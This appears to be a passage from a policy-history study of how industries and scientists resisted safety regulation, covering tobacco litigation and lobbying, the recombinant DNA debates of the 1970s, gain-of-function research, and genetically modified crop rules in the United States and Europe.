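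In August 2006, after a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main cigarette companies had run a fraudulent scheme for more than 50 years. She wrote that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the effects of smoking. In its Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Justice Department quoted a concession in an internal Tobacco Institute document that the industry was open to the charge that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

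The companies contested the ruling. They had argued in the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met the specific requirements of the racketeering law, and a lawyer for Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, told The Washington Times (2009) that they still disagreed with the court's conclusions. But their appeal was about the law, and their counsel told the appeals judges that the companies had not challenged any finding of fact. The judges upheld nearly all of the ruling on liability.

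Kessler also rejected one part of the government's case, the allegation that the companies agreed not to develop safer cigarettes. The government's most striking example was Liggett's XA, which had taken twelve years and $15 million to develop. According to the Justice Department, Liggett dropped it after Brown & Williamson threatened Liggett's "very existence" and warned that it could lose its place in the Tobacco Institute and in the companies' joint legal defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler concluded the government had not proved that companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. The XA story is therefore evidence that one firm may have pressured another, but weaker evidence of an industry-wide pact.

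### The labelling law of 1965

In January 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, issued a rule that would have required a warning about death from cancer on every pack and in every advertisement. Some states and cities were considering warnings of their own. For the first time the companies faced a serious safety rule, and they turned to Congress to stop it. Their lobbyist was Earle Clements, a former senator from Kentucky who had been Lyndon Johnson's deputy in the Senate.

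The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required each pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". Until the middle of 1969, it also prohibited requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements for packs that carried the label. Congress had replaced a strong federal rule with a mild one and stopped the states from going further, which made the warning a ceiling in the sense used earlier.

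The companies also gained in court, because they could tell a jury that a smoker who fell ill had been warned. When Congress renewed the law in 1970, it banned cigarette advertisements from radio and television but also barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court decided that the 1970 version blocked lawsuits claiming that advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not lawsuits claiming fraud.

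That exception mattered later. The Justice Department's case history, *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, records a 2003 decision that the labelling law did not prevent the government's racketeering suit.

### Smokers' rights groups and vapers

By the 1980s the main threat came from local rules against smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The Tobacco Institute could lobby Congress, but hundreds of city councils wanted to hear from residents, so the companies tried to create a public following. R.J. Reynolds supported local smokers' rights groups, and in 1993 Philip Morris set up the National Smokers Alliance with the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* classifies smokers' rights groups as industry front groups, which hide or play down their ties to tobacco companies and can be mobilized quickly against smoking restrictions.

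Some of the support was real. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had its own reasons for arguing that employers should not refuse to hire people for what they did at home. It also received money from Philip Morris. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* quotes a letter in which an ACLU official said the company gave the organization $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 for its work on workplace liberties. Philip Morris also played a key part in New Hampshire's law protecting smokers, and the bill's sponsor said that one of the company's lobbyists had brought it forward.

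Smokers were hard to organize. Surveys have long found that most of them want to quit, and few people will spend an evening at a council meeting to defend a habit they regret. Clean-air rules also required them only to step outside to smoke.

Many users of electronic cigarettes, known as vapers, had quit smoking by switching to them and believed that a ban on their preferred flavour might send them back to cigarettes. They had a national group, the Consumer Advocates for Smoke-Free Alternatives Association, and thousands of independent vape shops whose owners often vaped too. When New Orleans debated a smoke-free ordinance in 2015, casinos and bars formed a coalition against it, while local vapers testified at the hearing to keep e-cigarettes out of the text. *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana* reports that the national group sent alerts urging supporters to attend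 town halls and contact lawmakers. The city adopted the ordinance anyway.

Vapers had more success in Washington. In September 2019, after a federal survey found that more than a quarter of high school students had recently vaped, the Trump administration announced that it would remove every e-cigarette flavour except tobacco from the market. Vapers rallied near the White House under the slogan "We Vape, We Vote", and the Vapor Technology Association, a trade group, circulated polling from states that Trump needed to win in 2020. Trump hesitated in November, and the policy issued in January 2020 covered only cartridge devices such as Juul and exempted menthol as well as tobacco. Flavoured disposables and bottled liquids stayed on sale, and teenagers soon switched to the disposables.

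It is hard to say how much of this was the vapers' work, because the trade association supplied money and polling, and some of Trump's political advisers opposed the ban for their own reasons. There are good reasons to suspect similar campaigns elsewhere. *New image, same tactics* reports that an Australian retailers' association signed an A$250,000 contract in 2020 to lobby the government on e-cigarettes. The association hired Burson Cohn & Wolfe, which also had contracts with Philip Morris International and was the successor to the firm behind the National Smokers Alliance. Yet many vapers would have spoken up without being asked, unlike the members of most smokers' rights groups.

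Winning in 2020 did not make flavours permanently legal. Under a 2009 tobacco law, each e-cigarette needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency later refused applications for more than a million flavoured products. In April 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the agency in a case about those refusals. By that summer the FDA had authorized e-cigarettes only in tobacco and menthol flavours, though shops still sold many others illegally. Several states, including Massachusetts and California, ban most flavours. The dispute continued into 2026 under roughly these rules, with federal officials judging flavours product by product and states free to be stricter.

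### How the front broke

For four decades the cigarette companies fought every smoker's lawsuit and never paid to settle one. In March 1996 Liggett broke with the others and agreed to give a share of its future profits to settle a large class action and the claims of five states, which were suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. A year later it settled with more states, acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and handed over internal documents. In April 1997 the Alaska State Legislature (1997) invited Arizona's attorney general to speak about the Liggett settlement as a tool against tobacco.

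By then Liggett had shrunk to about 2 per cent of the market and had little cash, so a single large verdict could have destroyed it. Its controlling owner, Bennett LeBow, was also trying to take over R.J. Reynolds's parent company, and a settlement that could extend to a merged firm might have attracted that company's shareholders. The old threat to exclude Liggett from the joint defence mattered much less because the defence no longer looked safe. Leaving also helped Liggett later. Kessler found it not liable in 2006, and the *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not apply to it.

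The larger companies tried together to end the lawsuits. In June 1997 they offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation if Congress limited their liability. A Senate bill then raised the payment and removed most of the liability protection, so the companies opposed it and spent about $40 million on advertising against it. The bill died in June 1998.

In November 1998, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, promising to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and accepting limits on marketing. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains that the agreement also dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and a third joint body that studied indoor air. Judge Kessler later prohibited the companies from rebuilding these organizations.

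The settlement still protected the companies that signed it. States passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the agreement to put money into escrow for future claims, so that cheap new brands could not easily undercut the companies making settlement payments. This fits George Stigler's argument that industries use regulation to limit competition.

After 1998 the companies more often lobbied alone. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* reports that Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked separately to influence an expert report that the FDA had commissioned on less harmful tobacco products. When the European Union considered smoke-free policy, organizations linked to tobacco sent 35 submissions and health organizations sent 81. Industry representatives quoted in *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy*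 said there had "not been much commitment".

The clearest split came over the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco in June 2009. Philip Morris had supported such a law for years and negotiated its terms with health campaigners. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes, so restrictions on advertising and new products would make it harder for competitors to catch up. It also had the most lawyers and scientists to deal with a regulator. Some of its managers may have sincerely wanted a more respectable business, but the commercial reasons would have been enough to explain its support. The industry coalition splintered as Kennard's model predicts, which helped the law pass after a decade of failed attempts.

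The companies still cooperated in court after disagreeing over the law in Congress. Philip Morris did not join R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard when they sued that August to overturn the law's marketing restrictions. But all three asked the appeals court to set aside part of the racketeering judgment as moot, arguing that the new law removed any likelihood of future fraud.

### An old product in a study of new technologies

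Cigarettes are an awkward case for a study of emerging technologies, because factories had been mass-producing them for some seventy years by the time of the Plaza meeting. In October 1953 a Philip Morris executive cited industry figures showing that 47 per cent of Americans aged 15 and over smoked. The industry already had growers, warehouses and shops in every state, and legislators from tobacco-growing districts who would defend it. Because a start-up with a new product has none of these, the strength of the tobacco lobby is weak evidence of how hard a young industry would fight.

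The cigarette case calls for caution in using public disagreement among independent experts as a sign that harm is disputed. The evidence that smoking was harmful was new in 1953, and experts disagreed partly for that reason. But by 1964 the companies had spent ten years financing and publicizing disagreement, so an observer could not easily tell which sceptical scientists were independent. The dispute that Congress heard in 1965 was largely one the companies had paid for.

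E-cigarettes fit the study better than cigarettes do. They reached the US market only around 2007, experts still disagree about their long-term effects, and the first people to defend them in large numbers were customers and small shopkeepers. The trade association and the big companies joined these existing supporters, whereas the cigarette makers had to seek out public support.

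## Why did biologists who had asked for caution fight a recombinant DNA law?

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new way of joining genes from different organisms. Three years later at least five of the eleven were working against a federal law to regulate the research. By then they thought the danger was much smaller than they had feared. They also didn't want outsiders to run the safety rules, an objection that appeared before there was much reassuring evidence.

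### Joining genes

Researchers make recombinant DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that each cut DNA at a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave short single strands at the cut, called sticky ends because they pair with any other end cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can therefore splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut.

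In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, described the plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But after asking other scientists, he postponed the experiment that autumn.

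### The 1974 letter and Asilomar

The alarm spread in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, where Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy gave the task to Berg.

In the letter that followed, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had evaluated the risks. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international conference.

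About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and discussed two ways of containing the organisms. Physical containment used equipment such as airlocks and safety cabinets, while biological containment used strains weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory.

On the third evening of the Asilomar meeting, a panel of lawyers explained negligence suits and workplace law, and one remarked that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), this made the scientists more determined to agree, so that the world would see them finish what they had begun. The next day they voted to resume the research under safeguards, with only four or five hands raised against the statement. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who voted no, had already worried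 aloud about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH a few months after the meeting, was sympathetic to the scientists, but his account still suggests that they saw their own rules partly as a way to keep others from writing stricter ones. Some biologists objected to this at the time. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, told the conference in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own.

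### NIH guidelines and a moratorium in Cambridge

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory, the strictest of which needed airlocks and protective clothing. Researchers who ignored them could lose their NIH grants. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because they were easier to revise and scientists would accept them more readily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines are a borderline case of a safety rule because they were a condition of public funding, so a company using its own money had no grant to lose.

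On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held its first hearing on the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban it. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that the council stopped the work for three months and then for four more. Meanwhile, a board of nine citizens questioned experts for five months, as *A Controversy On Tape* describes. The board recommended allowing research that followed the NIH guidelines, and the council agreed in February 1977.

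Many Harvard professors resented the wait. The rule applied in only one city and put scientists there behind researchers elsewhere. That spring, researchers at the University of California made a discovery that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued themselves.

### The bills of 1977

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills on recombinant DNA that members of Congress introduced over a few years. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and mildest, which would have temporarily replaced local rules with federal ones. More ambitious proposals soon overtook it.

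The bill scientists feared most came from Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts. It would have created a national commission of eleven members, appointed by the president, to license and inspect laboratories. Six members had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported fines of up to $10,000 a day. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported that the Senate committee expected the bill to require 50 inspectors and cost $3.6 million in the first year. A competing House bill left regulation to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which included NIH, and let local committees inspect laboratories.

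The case for a law was serious. The guidelines didn't bind privately funded work, and some of the field's pioneers sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it. Kennedy's committee also argued that HEW was the wrong regulator because NIH paid for so much of the research. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, a critic of the research itself, saw the same conflict of interest.

### How the scientists organized

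The protests began at the Gordon Conferences, where the alarm over recombinant DNA had begun four years earlier. There were two letters, so sources give the number of signers as either 137 or 277. According to Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories*, 137 specialists in nucleic acids signed the first. At a five-day meeting on how organisms regulate their biology, 140 of the 164 participants signed the second, bringing the total to 277. The signers wrote that "no indication of actual danger has been uncovered" and called the proposed regulations "prior restraints", a term from censorship law.

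The American Society for Microbiology organized a more lasting effort. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist who had just finished a term as its president, gathered the leaders of more than two dozen scientific societies with some 500,000 members. They agreed that HEW should keep authority and be able to revise the standards quickly, and that researchers should have a substantial share of the seats on local committees. Halvorson met Kennedy but gained little. A House subcommittee's bill, however, satisfied most of the societies' principles. The societies objected mainly to the commission and to how much power Kennedy would give non-biologists.

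Other scientists lobbied through personal contacts. David Hogness of Stanford, a signer of the 1974 letter, argued to NIH in January 1977 that guidelines were better than a federal law (Hogness 1977). That June, Lederberg (1977) warned California's senators that the bills threatened scientific freedom. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, and Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, who had also signed the 1974 letter, helped lead furious lobbying against it. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed the bill that summer because he saw it as a restriction on academic freedom, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

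The signers of the 1974 letter had trouble producing a joint statement. On 13 September, Berg (1977) sent Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins four drafts, with ideas from Hogness and from Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen of Stanford. Zinder wanted to wait. Berg had also heard that day that Kennedy was withdrawing the commission bill, so the new letter might not be needed. They were still discussing it the next February, when Nathans (1978) agreed that it was time to speak publicly.

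Scientists also had new evidence. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had been one of the most cautious people at Asilomar, and in 1974 had argued for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee proposed. Curtiss then worked on disabling K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, so that it could not survive outside the lab. In April 1977 Curtiss wrote to Fredrickson that the original concerns had been overstated, and circulated many copies of the letter. In September Cohen sent NIH results showing that living bacteria could join pieces of DNA cut by a restriction enzyme. This suggested that some combinations people feared as unnatural could already arise in nature.

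### Harvard wanted a federal law

Universities had more money than individual scientists and a different aim. Harvard and two other universities formed a loose group known as Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent about 75 universities a monthly newsletter on the legislation. Harvard wanted Congress to pass a law, provided that it pre-empted local rules, so that no city could again impose its own moratorium. Harvard officials argued that overlapping rules wasted researchers' time and that scientists should not have to choose a university by its local regulations.

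Harvard drafted its own bill. According to Chira's *Playing to Win*, a congressional aide called the version later introduced in the House "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". The university would accept only legislation that included pre-emption, and it had withdrawn its support from an earlier House bill when an amendment weakened that clause.

Harvard organized against strict local rules and Kennedy's approach, but it supported federal safety regulation. The law it wanted would have made the NIH guidelines binding on companies and taken away most of a city's power to demand more. Some prominent scientists took similar positions. Maxine Singer, an organizer of Asilomar, urged in March 1977 that federal rules replace local ones and cover industry too (Singer 1977). Berg also wanted the guidelines to apply to companies, but objected to yearly licences, prison terms and large fines.

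Other biologists supported strong legislation. George Wald of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT wanted national rules partly because they feared that commercial interests would distort the research. Wald said that some professors who believed in the public's right to check the work kept quiet while Harvard lobbied.

Drug companies were less alarmed than universities. A trade-press article enclosed with the *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) reported that the companies thought they could meet federal rules better than other laboratories could. All the companies its reporters contacted said they were already following the NIH guidelines voluntarily. If the companies were right about their advantage, they had less reason than a university department to oppose a law.

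### Why no law passed

Kennedy's bill failed for different reasons than the House bills did. He put off action on it in September 1977, within three months of the first Gordon letter, while scientists were sending Congress evidence that the risk was small. The timing suggests that the scientists' campaign mattered a great deal. Several influential senators also disagreed with Kennedy about letting local governments go beyond federal rules, so the bill might have stalled anyway.

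Opposition from scientists explains less of what happened in the House, where their societies could accept most of the subcommittee's bill and Harvard wanted a version of it. Paul Rogers chaired the health subcommittee that shaped the legislation, and Harley Staggers chaired the full committee. Xconomy attributes the bill's failure partly to animosity between the two. Staggers bypassed Rogers by asking a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Rogers then wrote an alternative and persuaded Staggers to accept it.

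Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the legislation for the House, blamed confusion and inertia. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, he wrote that the White House, NIH, the relevant subcommittees and most scientists all agreed that the guidelines should bind everyone. But he argued that the 1977 bills contained so much administrative detail that amendments buried them, and that the most vocal scientists misunderstood administrative law. Zimmerman had a stake in the bills and may have underrated the objections.

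As a remedy, Zimmerman described a bill that would expire after two years, with fines of $5,000 instead of $10,000 a day. Fredrickson endorsed it. The bill allowed stricter local rules only if they were necessary to protect health or the environment. Universities lobbied for stronger pre-emption of local rules, and environmental groups lobbied against stronger pre-emption. Congress didn't pass this bill either. The fear was fading and the guidelines already covered most of the research, so few members had much reason to force a compromise.

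NIH had also made a law look less necessary. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of HEW, had the agency add lay members to its advisory committee. Fredrickson accepted the change reluctantly and later credited it with calming the dispute. NIH proposed loosening the guidelines while Congress was still debating. Pamela Lippe of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, called this a political move to soften the standards before a law could fix them in place. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals predated the bills then before Congress.

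A breach of the guidelines could have revived the case for legislation. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. According to Cook-Deegan, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, but did not mention the breach when they announced their success in May. A Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists that November. Congress still passed no law despite the public embarrassment, which suggests that the scientists' arguments were not the only reason the bills failed.

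The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, eased the requirements for work with *E. coli* and made researchers' own institutions responsible for enforcement. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organizers of Asilomar proposed abolishing the NIH committee and making the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee but relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. The American Society for Microbiology came to value the committee and in 1996 opposed an NIH director's attempt to abolish it.

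### Britain's statutory rules

Britain gave its controls legal force in August 1978, with regulations that required laboratories to notify the authorities before doing genetic manipulation. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already allowed this, so ministers needed no new statute or commission. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included scientists, trade union nominees and public-interest members, advised on each experiment. The detailed standards were not written into the regulations, so they were easy to change.

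British scientists objected to an early draft that defined genetic manipulation very broadly, and the government narrowed the definition. But they faced no hostile commission, and they helped write the advice. The United States also had a public health law on communicable disease that might have covered the research. In 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked HEW to use it, but the department's lawyers advised that doing so might exceed its authority.

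Both countries then loosened their controls. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), which compares the two, attributes much of this to commercial interests and international competition. European biologists worried about falling behind. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes one who had heard the 1974 pause described as a "closed shop" that protected the Americans' lead. It also finds that the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading researchers, influenced the American guidelines and their later relaxation, while trying to keep European rules in line with the American ones.

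### Were the opponents right about the risk?

The opponents were right that the research was much safer than people had feared. The strongest early evidence came from a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where about 50 specialists agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic germ. Some described tests on volunteers suggesting that the strain could not settle in the human gut. NIH scientists later fed mice *E. coli* that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected. The National Library of Medicine found no new epidemic germ from three decades of the research.

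In 1977, though, scientists knew less than their letters suggested. The Falmouth meeting covered only whether one weakened strain could cause an epidemic. Wright argued that this left out other hazards, such as those from using different organisms. King complained that NIH had no programme to measure the risks and was weakening the guidelines without scientific criteria. Some scientists also had money at stake, since Stanford had filed for a patent on the technique in November 1974 and Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976. But most signers of the Gordon letters had no such stake, and later evidence has supported them.

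Their predictions about a law are more doubtful. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, compared the proposed controls with Lysenkoism, the Soviet suppression of genetics. Sullivan thought the parallel questionable because Congress wanted to decide what was safe, whereas Soviet officials had decreed what was true. British research survived statutory rules. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, a former member of the NIH committee, judged that the American rules had not slowed research much either. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he estimated that Asilomar and the committee had delayed the science by two or three years at most. The most reasonable objection to Kennedy's commission was that it might have been slower than NIH to loosen its rules, but the two-year bill of 1978 would have posed little such danger.

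### Virologists and gain-of-function research

Virologists organized in a similar way in 2014, in a dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed experiments make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers then voluntarily paused this work for a year. Supporters said the experiments showed which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, while critics said an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

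In July 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for limits on making potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks. They suggested starting with a modern version of the Asilomar process. Within weeks, other researchers formed Scientists for Science, which argued that the work was essential and existing rules were adequate. That October, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of proposed experiments, which covered only a handful of projects in its first years.

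The Covid-19 pandemic made the question much more political because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. In January 2023, as federal advisers prepared to recommend wider review, 156 virologists published a defence of their field in American Society for Microbiology journals. They warned that broad restrictions would hamper vaccine research and preparation for the next outbreak. Later that year, Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic viruses. The Biden administration announced a broader federal review policy in May 2024.

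Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky proposed an independent board, closer to Kennedy's commission, that could refuse federal funding for high-risk research. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it that year. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the Biden policy, a deadline they missed. The biologists of 1977 had dealt with a divided Congress and an NIH director who shared most of their aims, whereas the virologists faced an executive order that needed no vote in Congress and that NIH had to carry out.

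## Who fought rules on genetically modified crops?

Seed companies, grain-exporting countries and many biologists organized against safety rules on genetically modified crops. They opposed the demands of environmental, consumer and small-farm groups, which campaigned against the crops and wanted governments to test, label or ban them. The opponents of these rules mostly won in the United States and lost badly in Europe, although the companies and crops were much the same. Their aims also changed over time. Monsanto, the company at the centre of the opposition, at first asked for federal regulation.

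Breeders make a genetically modified crop by altering its DNA in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Most early commercial varieties had one of two traits. Bt crops produce an insect-killing protein that comes from a soil bacterium. Herbicide-tolerant crops, such as Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans, survive a weedkiller, so farmers can spray it over the whole field. Both traits help farmers, but shoppers can't see or taste them.

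### Monsanto asks for rules

In late 1986, four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush at the White House. They wanted the federal government to regulate genetically modified food, according to *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001). "We told him that we have to be regulated," one recalled. Monsanto had no modified food products to sell yet, and the executives thought government rules would reassure a nervous public. A company planning paper from that October identified organized opposition from environmental groups as a major challenge and proposed recruiting critics as advisers.

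The Reagan administration had its own reason to act, because Congress was holding hearings and some members wanted a new law for the technology. According to Marden's *Risk and Regulation* (2003), the White House headed off such a law because officials and scientists feared that it would make the United States lose its lead. Instead, the administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* in June 1986, some months before the meeting with Bush. It concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate and divided the work among three agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would cover food, the Department of Agriculture would cover plants and most field trials, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would cover pesticides, including living ones.

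The framework leaned towards product-based regulation, in which regulators assess a new plant's traits rather than how it was made. Under process-based regulation, which the European Community chose in 1990, the use of genetic engineering is itself enough to trigger a special review.

### Did the rules favour large firms?

In *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*, Henry Miller, who headed the FDA's Office of Biotechnology from 1989 to 1993, accused Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Pioneer Hi-Bred of running the industry's trade associations for their own benefit. He argued that rules a large company could afford would keep out small competitors and university laboratories.

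Miller's best example was a 1994 EPA proposal to regulate plants that make their own insecticide as if the plants were pesticides. Several scientific societies criticized the agency's approach, including the American Society for Microbiology, which had organized biologists against a recombinant DNA law in 1977. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the main trade association, supported the approach. In 1995, an amendment to defund the policy survived a 210–210 vote in the House. BIO and Monsanto lobbied against the amendment, and it was dropped in negotiations with the Senate, where a senator from Monsanto's home state of Missouri chaired the subcommittee in charge.

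Compliance costs give this charge some support. Miller's *Tales of Woe* (2019) cites a survey that put the cost of bringing one new trait to market at $136 million, including $35.1 million for regulatory testing and registration. Monsanto, with crop and garden chemical sales of about $2.5 billion a year, could pay that, but a university department could not.

Small firms also had trouble with the rules. In 1987, Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed strawberry plants in California with bacteria altered to prevent frost damage. The EPA had classified frost as a pest and the bacteria as a pesticide, so the workers had to wear protective suits and respirators. The rules were supposed to calm the public, but newspapers around the world printed pictures of the workers, which alarmed people.

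Still, Miller quotes no small firm that objected to BIO's position, and firms' desire to reassure the public explains much of the same behaviour. Calgene, a small Californian company, sought the FDA's approval for its slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato and sold it with a label and a brochure about genetic engineering. Monsanto bought Calgene in 1997, but *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) describes a company that knew more about genes than about fruit and ruined shipments by packing the trucks badly. The evidence fits George Stigler's theory that firms seek rules that exclude rivals, but it does not show that exclusion was the purpose.

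Miller was also not neutral about the crops. The campaign site GMWatch quotes a New York Times report that Miller asked Monsanto to draft an article, and that the draft largely matched one Forbes published under Miller's name in 2015. This is a good reason to check Miller's statements about safety against other sources, but less of a reason to doubt the earlier charge against Monsanto.

### The 1992 food policy

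Monsanto's strategy changed after Robert Shapiro took over its agricultural division in 1990. The new managers believed that science had settled the safety question, and they wanted to reach the market quickly. On 26 May 1992, Vice President Dan Quayle announced a policy that suited them, under which the FDA would treat food from a modified plant like food from any other new variety. Companies would not have to label it or get approval before selling it.

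Some FDA scientists had argued for more oversight. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, called the assumption that genetic engineering had no worrying side effects "the industry's pet idea". The head of the agency's veterinary centre saw good scientific grounds for testing and reviewing every modified food before sale. The policy stayed voluntary, and the FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still describes pre-market consultations with companies on new varieties as voluntary.

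Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had fought biotechnology since the 1970s, responded with a "pure food campaign" and won support from small farming, consumer and animal rights groups in more than 30 countries. Rifkin later told the Times that mandatory tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilize people. Thomas Urban, a retired chief executive of Pioneer, also thought Monsanto should have insisted on labels. Both men were speaking with hindsight in 2001, when the industry was in trouble. Europe's experience is a reason to doubt them, since opposition was much stronger there despite mandatory approvals from 1990 and labels from 1997.

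The American industry's position on mandatory rules shifted with politics. BIO backed an FDA plan in 1993 to make companies register new foods before selling them, then withdrew its support in January 1995, two months after Republicans won control of Congress. In the early 2000s, the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology brought companies and their critics together to negotiate. According to *NGO war on biotechnology* (Miller and Conko, 2005), the companies were ready to accept mandatory notification, but the talks broke down because some consumer and environmental groups insisted on formal approval. Jonas Meckling found the same strategy in climate policy, where firms that expect a rule hedge by backing a mild one.

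### Why no front formed in Europe

Shipments of American soybeans that included genetically modified beans reached Europe in the autumn of 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Europeans were reluctant to trust official assurances about food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

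The industry was better organized to lobby in Brussels than to persuade the public. After the European Parliament rejected a law on biotechnology patents in 1995, by 240 votes to 188, the companies got a modified version through two years later. But in 1997 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller advised EuropaBio, the industry's new European trade association, to stay out of arguments about health and environmental risk and leave reassurance to governments. Monsanto ran its own advertising campaign in Britain in 1998, when opinion was already turning against the crops. The big seed companies did not launch a joint publicity campaign until April 2000, and they aimed it at North America.

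Supermarkets did the most damage to the industry's position. Iceland Foods, a British chain, announced that it would remove modified ingredients from its own-brand products, and nearly every large food retailer in western Europe followed. Mohorčich, drawing on research by Rachel Schurman and William Munro, argues that they gave way easily because a few large chains dominated European food retailing and competed fiercely on quality, so each had reason to match a rival's promise. They could still buy ordinary soybeans and maize, which kept the cost of changing low. They also didn't depend on seed companies, which needed the food chain to accept their crops. Supermarkets could therefore please customers at little cost by rejecting modified food, even though they belonged to the industry that was supposed to defend it.

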